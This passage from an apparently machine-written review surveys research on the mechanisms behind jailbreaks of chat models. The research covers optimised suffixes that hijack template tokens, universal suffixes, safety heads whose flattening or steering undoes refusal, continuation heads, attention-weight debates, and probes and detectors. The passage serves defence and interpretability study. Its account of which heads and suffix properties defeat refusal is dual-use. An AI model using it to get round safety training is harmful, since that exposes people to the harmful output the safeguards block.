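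GCG's search method may explain why optimised suffixes score higher than handwritten ones, though this explanation is not established. GCG keeps changes that make an affirmative opening more likely, and that opening depends directly on the last template token. The search therefore favours tokens that strongly influence the place where Ben-Tov and colleagues measure dominance. A person writing a jailbreak doesn't have this feedback and relies on meaning, for instance by giving the model a role to play or a reason to cooperate. That may change how the model treats the request without the jailbreak text making an unusually large contribution to the template tokens.

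Ben-Tov and colleagues have much better causal evidence than Hu and colleagues, whose evidence for the distraction account is mostly correlational but covers a wider range of wrappers.

Optimised and handwritten wrappers could still share a mechanism later in the model's computation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) finds evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful the prompt appears in the model's activations, and suggests that different kinds of jailbreak may have this in common. The two kinds of wrapper could cause this reduction in different ways, with only the optimised ones dominating the template tokens.

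However, not every measurement shows that loss. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppresses the refusal signal, and they contrast this with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which suffixes hardly altered the model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. The studies may disagree partly because they measure at different tokens. A suffix can weaken or remove a harmfulness signal at the template tokens, but not at the request's own tokens.

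### Suffixes that work on many requests

Some suffixes work on only a few requests, while others made by the same search also work on many requests that the search never used. Researchers call the second kind *universal*. Ben-Tov and colleagues asked whether universal suffixes dominate the template tokens more than other suffixes do.

They measured each suffix's dominance at layer 20 and compared it with the share of harmful requests on which the suffix worked. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). If the relationship is roughly linear, dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in that share (0.55 squared), or between 22% and 38% at the ends of the interval, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

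Still, 30% is a fair amount for a measure that ignores the direction of the suffix's contribution. The result also links the account to a practical risk. A universal suffix is more dangerous than one that works on a single request because an attacker can reuse it without running the search again.

The correlation persists among attempts that the model refused. If one suffix works on 60 of 100 requests and another works on 10, the first will still tend to have the higher dominance score on a request where both fail. The score therefore reflects how strong a suffix is in general, and a high value doesn't show that the model complied with a particular request.

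Strong hijacking also occurs when the model refuses, which is a fair objection to the claim that hijacking explains why it complies. Hu and colleagues' results for Gemma2 9B raise the same problem for the distraction account.

One way to defend the account is to say that the outcome depends on the suffix's dominance relative to the strength of the refusal signal the request produces. A suffix that overcomes a weak refusal signal might fail against a stronger one, so failed attempts with high dominance would be unsurprising. Universal suffixes would be those strong enough to overcome the signal on most requests. If this is right, a single suffix should have higher relative dominance on the requests where it succeeds than on those where it fails, a prediction that the correlation across suffixes doesn't test.

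The other possibility is that some suffixes dominate the template tokens without pushing them away from refusal, a difference the score doesn't capture. In that case a better measure would track the suffix's effect on the refusal direction as well as how strongly it dominates the tokens. Weakening the hijacking during a real attack is a more direct test than either correlation, and the researchers' own defence, Hijacking Suppression, aims to do this.

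### Heads that feed the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues had already measured the effect on the refusal direction in a smaller experiment in 2024, and they also used the word "hijack". They worked with Qwen 1.8B Chat and one optimised suffix that worked against it. They ran each of 128 harmful requests that the model refused alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

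The researchers measured how closely the activation at the last token of the prompt lined up with the refusal direction. The alignment was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, it dropped sharply, almost to the level of the harmless requests. The extra length can't explain the drop, because the random suffixes were just as long.

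To find out which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers measured each component's direct contribution to the refusal signal by taking the dot product of its output at the last token with the refusal direction. They then examined how each kind of suffix affected the eight attention heads that contributed most on harmful requests.

The contributions of these heads fell far more with the optimised suffix than with random ones. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but with the optimised suffix they attended to the suffix instead. The random suffixes again serve as a check, because heads chosen for their high contributions in one condition tend to contribute somewhat less in any other, and this would affect both kinds of suffix alike.

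The experiment also avoids the weakness of a median over all heads, which includes many unrelated to refusal. Arditi and colleagues measured attention in heads that demonstrably write to the refusal direction, and in those heads attention moved away from the request while the refusal signal fell. This fits a narrower version of distraction, in which the request loses attention in the heads that matter for refusal. It also fits hijacking, because the same heads now attend to the suffix.

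The evidence is also limited in other ways. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers one model and one suffix, and that it doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. They observed the attention shift but didn't reverse it, so they can't say whether restoring attention to the request would restore refusal. Their method also measures only each head's direct contribution to one direction. A head can affect refusal indirectly by changing what later layers compute. Joad and colleagues also found that several components of refusal remain after a refusal direction is removed. Important heads could therefore be missing from the eight.

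*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the suffix to the refusal direction across several models and suffix-based attacks. It finds that tokens in these suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Weakening their influence cut attack success by 84% in the best case and by less in others. This intervention is stronger evidence than an observed shift in attention.

The finding may seem odd because an attention sink normally carries little information and should contribute little to the template tokens. According to the paper, the sink tokens in a suffix make changes along the refusal direction, and these changes add up from layer to layer until they suppress the refusal signal. Changes that are small in each layer can therefore decide the outcome if they are in the same direction. A dominance score taken at one layer would understate this effect, which may be part of why the score at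 layer 20 explains only about 30% of the differences between suffixes.

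## The view that refusal depends on a small set of attention heads

A third account of jailbreaks is that refusal depends on a few *safety heads*, which successful jailbreaks weaken. If this is right, a median over all heads is weak evidence about refusal. Arditi and colleagues' result for one suffix on a small Qwen model fits this account.

This view needs separate evidence for two claims. The first is that refusal depends on a few attention heads when a harmful request is undisguised, and the second is that jailbreak prompts work by weakening those heads. Even if the first is true, a jailbreak could work by strengthening other components that counteract those heads, without weakening the heads themselves.

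### Scoring a head by what changes without it

The idea goes back to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They ablated one head at a time and compared the model's output probabilities for a harmful request with and without it:

importance of head h = D_KL(p ‖ p_h)

Here p is the original set of probabilities and p_h is the set with head h ablated. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers reason that a model refuses different harmful requests in very similar ways, so a large change in the probabilities probably moves the model towards compliance.

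A head can score high without supporting refusal. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.90, complies with probability 0.05 and produces nonsense with probability 0.05. Ablating one head changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, while ablating another changes them to 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. Both heads score 0.51, but only the first ablation makes the model more likely to comply. The score measures how much a head affects the output, so researchers also have to check the model's answers after ablation to tell whether the head supports refusal.

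Zhou and colleagues therefore generated answers to plain harmful requests from three public collections, each time ablating the head that scored highest for that request. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 7B, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base. A single head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters.

These figures come from *flattening*, a kind of ablation that leaves the head running but makes it give equal weight to every token it can attend to. A head that had put 0.60 of its weight on a harmful word in a 30-token prompt would instead put about 0.03 there and pass on a plain average of the whole prompt. Another ablation, *shrinking*, reduces the head's output to almost nothing and had a smaller effect in both models.

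Choosing a new head for each request doesn't show whether the same heads matter for harmful requests in general. To test this, the researchers measured how far ablating each head shifted the main patterns in the model's final-layer activations over a whole collection of such requests. They then built up a group of heads, adding the one that caused the largest further shift at each step. Flattening a group of three gave a harmful-answer rate of 72% in Llama-2 7B. Larger groups gave lower rates only because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failure to answer.

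They also flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn. Flattening most heads made almost no difference, and the few that mattered were the same on two collections of requests. This is better evidence that refusal depends on a few heads than the effect of the top head alone, because it shows that damaging an arbitrary head doesn't usually stop the model refusing.

Helpfulness changed little. On five standard tests of reading, reasoning and science knowledge, the flattened model usually scored higher than models whose less important parameters had been removed by two common methods. But all five tests are multiple choice, so they might not detect a decline in the quality of the model's longer writing.

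Safety training may not have created these heads. The chat model still refused nearly as well when Zhou and colleagues replaced its attention parameters with those of its base model. The safety heads of Llama-2 and Vicuna also overlapped considerably. One explanation is that the heads learn to pick out harmful content before safety training, which then teaches other parts of the model to respond by refusing.

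### Scoring a head by what it writes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score heads without ablating them first. They take each head's output o_h at the last token of the prompt and measure its length along the refusal direction r:

score of head h = |o_h · r| / ‖r‖

Taking the absolute value of the dot product removes its sign. A head that pushes the model two units towards refusal and one that pushes it two units away both score 2, so the ranking mixes heads that support refusal with any that oppose it.

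The researchers then silenced the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful requests and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to assess the answers. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and two generations of Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all four, silencing a moderate number of heads substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. In one example, silencing 50 heads, about 5% of the total, made Llama-3 answer in detail a request it had previously refused.

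The ranking was consistent across requests, with several heads in Llama-2 near the top for all 50. But the effect of silencing more heads is hard to interpret. With 50 heads silenced, the older Qwen model never replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, but it did so 36% of the time with 150 silenced and 46% with 200. A classifier would count these confused replies as harmless, so a low rate of harmful answers with that many heads silenced is weak evidence about refusal.

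Huang and colleagues found most of their safety heads in the middle and later layers, and they note that Zhou and colleagues found theirs mainly in early ones. Both groups studied Llama-2 7B, so a difference between models can't explain this, but a difference in how they scored heads might. An early head can affect refusal by passing information about harm to later layers, without writing much along the refusal direction. Ablating such a head would reveal its importance, which projecting its output onto the refusal direction could miss.

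### What jailbreak prompts do to these heads

Huang and colleagues added up the scores of the top eight safety heads in Llama-2 and compared the totals for plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. The total was significantly lower for every attack they tried, including optimised suffixes and AutoDAN's readable wrappers. Different attacks weakened different heads. One attack almost completely cancelled an important head's contribution and raised another head's score, but the total still fell.

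Because the scores have no sign, the head whose score rose could have had a stronger effect either for or against refusal. An attack that changed a head's effect from +2 to −2 would not show up at all, because the score would stay at 2. The comparison also lacks a baseline like the random suffixes Arditi and colleagues used, so some of the fall could be due to the added length.

Yin and colleagues trace the refusal direction in a middle layer back through the value and output matrices to find which direction in each earlier head's output feeds it. A head's score is its output along that direction at the end of the instruction. They keep the score's sign and analyze the heads that attacks weaken separately from the rest. The tracing skips the MLP layers, so it can miss contributions to refusal that pass through them.

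They then compare how the scores are distributed for different kinds of prompt, using the *overlap coefficient*:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of a head's scores for two kinds of prompt. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For a simplified example, sort one head's scores into three bands:

| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Successful jailbreak prompts |
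| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The overlap between harmless and harmful requests is the sum of the smaller share in each band, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. This is below the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so they would count the head as responding to harm. The overlap between harmful requests and jailbreak prompts is also 0.4, so the attack changes the head's behaviour. Because the attack lowers the scores, the researchers would call this an *adversarially compromised head*. If the attack had raised the scores, it would be a *safety-aligned head*. If the second overlap had been above 0.5, the head would belong to a third group, heads that respond to harm and stay stable under attack.

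| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 |
| Stable under attack | 43 | 80 |
| Compromised | 20 | 21 |
| Safety-aligned | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads are in the first four layers, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the threshold, so the figure of "about 20" compromised heads partly reflects the threshold chosen. In Llama-3, lowering it to 0.4 leaves 7 compromised heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45. The researchers report that their main conclusions hold across this range.

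To test whether the compromised heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests, which the models had almost always refused. Changing eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing all the compromised heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, while changing the same number of random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. This is strong evidence that a signal against refusal in these few heads is enough to make the models comply. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks always work this way.

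They also asked which part of a jailbreak prompt changes the heads. The harmful request contributed about equally to compromised and safety-aligned heads. The wrapper's contribution to the compromised heads was negative, with a median of about −1.5 standard deviations relative to harmless prompts, and its contribution to the safety-aligned heads was positive and about the same size. This supports part of the hijacking account, since what the wrapper contributes seems to matter as well as what the request loses. The analysis also covers attacks besides optimised suffixes, and it measures the direction of the contribution, which Ben-Tov and colleagues' dominance score does not.

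The same measurement makes the safety-aligned heads harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues see them as evidence that the model still detects harm after a successful attack, and use the surviving signal to identify attacks. But if the wrapper causes most of the rise, these heads may partly be responding to unusual text. Putting the same wrappers around harmless requests would help to separate that response from a response to harm.

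The safety-aligned heads also account for only a modest part of the refusal-related signal that remains during successful attacks. In Llama-2, the average strength of this signal in later heads was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful attacks, a drop of almost half. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered it further, to 0.181. Because the average ignores sign, some of the remaining activity may oppose refusal.

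### Heads that favour continuing

A model could also comply because something else outweighs its refusal signal. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* that this happens when safety training conflicts with the model's earlier training to continue whatever text it receives. They studied a jailbreak in which the refused and successful prompts differ only in the position of one short phrase, so length and vocabulary can't explain the different outcomes.

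The researchers copied activations between the two kinds of prompt, one head at a time, to find the heads that most affected the output. In Llama-2 7B these were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The paper describes copying activations from the successful jailbreak into the refused prompt, but its formula would then give the highest score to a head that changed nothing. The formula makes sense if the copying went the other way.

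The later tests don't depend on that formula. Deng and colleagues silenced each of the top ten heads and checked how often the jailbreak succeeded. They called a head a *safety head* if success rose without it and a *continuation head* if success fell. A fall could also mean that the model had lost a head it needs to write coherent answers, so they also amplified the heads by multiplying their outputs by five. The table gives the resulting attack success rates for Llama-2 7B, as judged by GPT-4.

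| Source of harmful requests | No change | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The two kinds of head do appear to have opposite effects, because general damage to the model wouldn't explain why amplifying continuation heads makes the attack succeed more often. However, the judge received at most 32 tokens of each answer, which is enough to tell whether the model began to comply but often too little to tell whether the full answer would have been harmful.

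Safety heads also seem to do different jobs in different models. Deng and colleagues used a version of Zhao and colleagues' test, in which the model has to judge whether an instruction is harmful instead of responding to it. Silencing the safety heads cut Llama-2's detection of harmful instructions from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that they help it recognise harm. In Qwen2.5 7B, detection stayed at 97.1% when the researchers silenced the heads but fell to 44.6% when they amplified them fivefold. They conclude that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, and that amplifying them made the model refuse even when it should have confirmed that an instruction was harmful. The silencing result is the firmer evidence, because amplifying the heads fivefold could also have disrupted the model in other ways.

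This account covers only two 7B models and one kind of jailbreak. If it holds more widely, a wrapper could succeed by strengthening the heads that favour continuing, without reducing the model's attention to the request. Neither the attention rate nor the total for the top safety heads would necessarily reveal such an attack.

### Training models to rely on more heads

If refusal is fragile because it depends on a few heads, spreading it over more heads should make jailbreaks harder. Huang and colleagues tested this by retraining their four models on answers to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads at each step. A model trained this way can't depend on any particular head being available. They mixed in ordinary instructions, with every head switched on, to preserve the models' general ability.

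After training, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers silenced heads. The models also resisted attacks far better. On Llama-2, the success rate of an improved version of GCG fell from 80% to 0%, and that of an adaptive attack fell from 100% to 0%. Qwen2 improved less evenly, with one version of AutoDAN still succeeding on 21% of requests, down from 100%. General test scores changed slightly, and the models did not become consistently more likely to refuse harmless questions.

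These results compare each retrained model with its original, so they don't show how much of the gain came from switching off heads and how much from the extra safety training. Deng and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2 suggest that ordinary training can make a model much harder to jailbreak. Standard fine-tuning reduced their jailbreak's success rate from 26% to 8% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. The fairest test of whether refusal depends on a small set of heads would be to train two models on the same data, switching off heads in only one, and attack both.

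Deng and colleagues propose a defence that compares the model's output with safety heads amplified to its output with continuation heads amplified, and shifts the answer towards the first as the model writes. Attack success on Qwen2.5 fell from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 30% and 67%, so the gain depended on choosing the right heads. The method also lowered Qwen2.5's instruction-following score from 72.5% to 61.6%, but a second model trained to imitate the adjusted one scored 71.9% and was at least as resistant to the jailbreak.

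### The dispute over how concentrated refusal is

Four of these studies examined the same model, Llama-2 7B, and found important heads in different places.

| Study | What makes a head important | Where most of these heads are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Flattening its attention changes the model's output or activations | Early layers |
| Huang and colleagues | Its output is large along the refusal direction | Middle and later layers |
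| Deng and colleagues | Copying its activation between refused and successful prompts changes the output | Layers 15–17 and 25–27 |
| Yin and colleagues | Its refusal score falls under attack | Layers 0–3 |

The results could be consistent if early heads detect harmful content and later heads use that signal to produce a refusal. But then refusal would depend on a chain of heads through much of the model, and each method would find a different part of it. Yin and colleagues examined only layers 0 to 14 in Llama-2, so they couldn't have found the late heads that Deng and colleagues report.

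*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) challenges this view more directly. It reports that silencing up to 20 selected heads barely changed refusal in three models, whereas redirecting attention made two of them answer about a third of the harmful requests tested. This appears to contradict the earlier ablations, where changing a few heads was enough to undo refusal.

Part of the explanation may be that Srivastava and Panda selected the heads that attended most to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. A head can attend heavily to those instructions without contributing much to refusal. If the selected heads contributed little, silencing them would have little effect even if refusal depended on a few other heads.

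Silencing a head also differs from making it pass on other content, and Zhou and colleagues had already found a large gap between their effects. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of ablation added to Llama-2's rate of harmful answers, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| How the heads were chosen | Request collection | Flattening | Shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
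| Once for the whole collection | MaliciousInstruct | +68 | +2 |
| Once for the whole collection | JailbreakBench | +63 | 0 |
| Separately for each request | MaliciousInstruct | +46 | +22 |
| Separately for each request | JailbreakBench | +50 | +30 |

Shrinking the outputs of a single set of heads chosen for all requests had almost no effect. The 2026 finding is therefore less of a reversal than it appears, since the largest effects in the earlier work came from flattening. But the table isn't a clean comparison of the two interventions, because the ten highest-ranked heads for flattening and for shrinking had little overlap. Some of the gap may come from the choice of heads.

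Redundancy would explain why the type of intervention matters. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5. Silencing two heads leaves a total of 8, so the model still refuses. If those two heads write −2 each instead, they also cancel part of what the other eight add. The total is then 8 − 4 = 4, and the model complies. This would also explain why Yin and colleagues, who pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal, needed only eight heads, while Huang and colleagues give an example with 50 silenced.

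Srivastava and Panda favour redundancy as the explanation for their result, but they haven't tested it. If other heads take over, those heads should contribute more to the refusal signal when the selected heads are silenced. If the selected heads had little to do with refusal, silencing them should hardly change the signal, and the other heads would have nothing to make up for.

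## The view that attention weights are weak evidence about refusal

The accounts based on distraction, hijacking and safety heads all rely on measurements of attention. A sceptic could object that attention weights may not show which parts of a prompt caused the model's answer. The failure may also occur after the attention step, so that the model detects that a request is harmful but complies anyway.

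### The dispute over attention as explanation

The doubts about attention weights come from a 2019 dispute over much simpler models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and this average determines the prediction.

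Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much removing the word changed the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with word removal. On a task of sorting posts into baseball and hockey, its τ with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and word removal usually agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

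To test the other requirement, they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same.

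The results differed for one task, identifying diabetes from hospital records. Moving the attention to other words changed the prediction when a record indicated diabetes, probably because a few words were near-certain signs of the disease, but very different weights gave the same prediction when it didn't. Refusal may resemble this task, since words such as "explode" can trigger it. If so, attention weights should reveal more about why a model refuses than about why it complies, because compliance doesn't depend on finding any particular word.

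Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a classifier's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. On four collections of texts, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. When only one of them did, it was usually removing the largest weight. The largest weight therefore carries some information, but it rarely determines the decision alone.

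Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the model's decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, more than half of the texts took fewer removals when items were removed in order of gradient than in order of attention weight. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the evidence of weak agreement but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, so a researcher who inserts weights separately for each review may choose weights that no trained model would produce.

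They therefore trained complete models to match the original model's predictions on every text while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, which were about as accurate as the originals. But the attention in these models could not move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested before the predictions changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the original weights were arbitrary, they should have helped this network no more than equal weights or weights from the models trained to attend differently. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1.

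| Task | Equal weights | Original weights | Weights trained to differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the alternative weights matched them only on the anaemia task. So the original weights contain information about which words matter, even where other weights could produce the same prediction.

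Some of the tasks were also poor tests of attention. On the baseball and hockey posts, the task with the lowest agreement in Jain and Wallace's study, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.934, compared with 0.942 for normal attention. Shuffling the weights can't do much damage when the model performs almost as well with equal weights.

### What carries over to chat models

Serrano and Smith note that they did not test models with several attention heads or with self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to each other. Chat models have both, and they have no recurrent network, so attention is their only means of moving information between tokens. A chat model therefore can't do without attention as a whole, although many individual heads may be dispensable.

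The mixing of information does carry over to transformers. In the recurrent models, each word's vector already contained information from the words around it, so a large weight on a position didn't necessarily mean that the word there was important. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

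A chat model mixes information across tokens at every layer, so by the middle layers the tokens of a suffix can contain information from the harmful request before them. A head that attends to the suffix may then still bring information about harm to the template tokens. The attention rate would fall, but the model would lose less of this information than the fall suggests. This can't happen with a wrapper placed entirely before the request, because its tokens can't attend to the request.

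Substituting other attention weights has also been tested on refusal, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues flattened heads, making them attend equally to every token, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. This undermined refusal only when they applied it to a few particular heads, so the sceptics' view seems to hold for most heads but not for those few.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates that attention weights averaged over heads may reveal little. It studies instructions not to use a certain word, which language models sometimes fail to follow. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it followed the instruction. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper cautions that weights show where information is routed, not whether the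 model uses it. Because these figures are averages over heads, a few heads could still differ greatly between the two outcomes.

### How attention sinks distort an average

Attention sinks are one reason such averages are hard to interpret. A head's weights have to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads put it on the separator tokens in such cases, and found that changing the weights on these tokens didn't affect the model's predictions.

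Kobayashi and colleagues found that these separators contribute little despite their large weights, which supports this explanation. The same tendency is weaker for the marker that opens every input, where the rank correlation between weight and content length is −0.34, and for commas and full stops, where it is −0.25. However, sinks in jailbreak suffixes can help suppress the refusal signal.

Suppose a model has ten heads, and we average the weight they give to the request. Nine heads put nearly all their weight on a sink and almost none on the request. The tenth carries the information about harm. The table shows each head's weight on the request.

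| | Request alone | With wrapper A | With wrapper B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the nine sink heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The head that carries harm information | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean weight | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.078 |
| Median attention rate | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Wrapper A removes two-thirds of the weight from the only head that matters, yet the median attention rate stays at 1. Wrapper B doesn't change that head, but the median falls to 0.4 because the attention sinks take a little more of the weight in the other nine heads. The mean is a better measure here because it falls further with wrapper A than with wrapper B, but it still drops by a quarter with wrapper B, which has no effect on the information about harm.

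Something like wrapper B may have happened in Gemma2 9B, which mostly kept refusing while its median attention rate fell. Testing this would require the attention rates of individual heads and evidence of which heads support refusal.

### Why the content of a word matters

Summing attention weights over all the words of a request causes a similar problem, because some words have much more content to pass on than others. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT draws less from common words mainly by giving them shorter content vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its content vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

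Suppose a request has two words that matter for the calculation, "how" with a content length of 0.5 and "poison" with a content length of 3. Each word contributes its attention weight multiplied by its content length.

| | Request alone | With wrapper C | With wrapper D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on "how" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weight on "poison" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Attention rate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
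| Contribution of "how" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Contribution of "poison" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Even for the plain request, "how" has twice the attention weight of "poison" but contributes a third as much. Attention and contribution also rank the wrappers in opposite orders. Wrapper C is more distracting by the attention rate, but it leaves the contribution of "poison" unchanged, while wrapper D removes three-quarters of it.

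The example is deliberately extreme. Content lengths in BERT were typically 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average, and at those lengths only words with similar weights would swap ranks. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to match German words with their English translations in a translation model, and compared the results with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using weight times content length. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of measure, since the average over all layers had an error rate of 68.5% with weights alone and 60.4% with content included. If the same holds for refusal, finding the right heads and layers will improve the evidence more than replacing the weights will.

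The objection is also weaker for suffix attacks. A suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens, so it can't change the content that a head takes from them. If the weight on "poison" halves in a given head, the contribution of "poison" halves too. The objection is stronger when researchers add up weights over many words and heads, or compare the request with the suffix, whose content may be quite different. Ben-Tov and colleagues' dominance score avoids some of this problem by including the content. A wrapper before the request can change even the content of "poison", so the weight alone is a less reliable guide.

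### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

The other sceptical argument accepts that attention carries information about harm, but holds that jailbreaks work later. It rests mainly on Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They measure how harmful an instruction appears to the model at its last token, using the average activations of known harmful and harmless instructions, μ_harmful and μ_harmless:

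harm signal = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Here h is the activation in a given layer and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive value means the activations are closer to those of harmful instructions. The refusal signal has the same form, but it uses activations at the last template token and compares refused with accepted instructions.

Even without a jailbreak, a model may refuse a request it represents as harmless or comply with one it represents as harmful. The harm signal was low for harmless instructions that the model refused and positive for many harmful instructions that it accepted.

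On most jailbreak prompts the refusal signal turned negative, but the harm signal varied with the attack. Zhao and colleagues later used the harm signal as a detector, *Latent Guard*, and tested it on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. Its accuracy on these prompts is the percentage that the model still represented as harmful.

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Ready-made wrappers | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
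| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

Nearly all the successful suffix attacks left the harm signal positive. Persuasion, which rewords the request, often turned it negative, so in those cases the model seems not to have registered the harm. The argument that jailbreaks work after the model has recognised harm therefore fits suffixes much better than persuasion. The results for ready-made wrappers show that whether the argument fits can also depend on the model.

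The figures for suffixes may overstate how well the detector works. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless instructions that the models had refused, so it wasn't labelling everything harmful. But those instructions had no suffix, and unreadable text might itself push the signal towards harmful. Only a test on harmless requests with the same suffixes could rule that out.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest why their results appear to disagree with *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which found that effective jailbreaks make a prompt look less harmful. That line of work measures at the last template token, where a jailbreak prompt may resemble a harmless one only because the model is about to accept both.

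Zhao and colleagues also trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept other harmful instructions, but the harm signal hardly changed. This result supports the sceptical view because the instructions had no wrapper text that could have drawn attention away from them. However, the training may have changed the models' attention patterns.

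### Probes across 35 attack methods

If jailbreaks shared a single mechanism, such as a loss of attention to the request, success might look similar in the activations whatever the method. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested how far this is true. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and report 10,800 jailbreak attempts. (That is 300 more than 35 × 300, a difference that would fit if the total includes the plain requests.)

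They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automated judge to decide which attempts succeeded. The median success rate across methods ranged from 2% to 26%, depending on the model. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict whether an attempt will succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

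When the training and test prompts came from the same methods, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time during training. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently better only on the Mistral model, which the researchers describe as lacking safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

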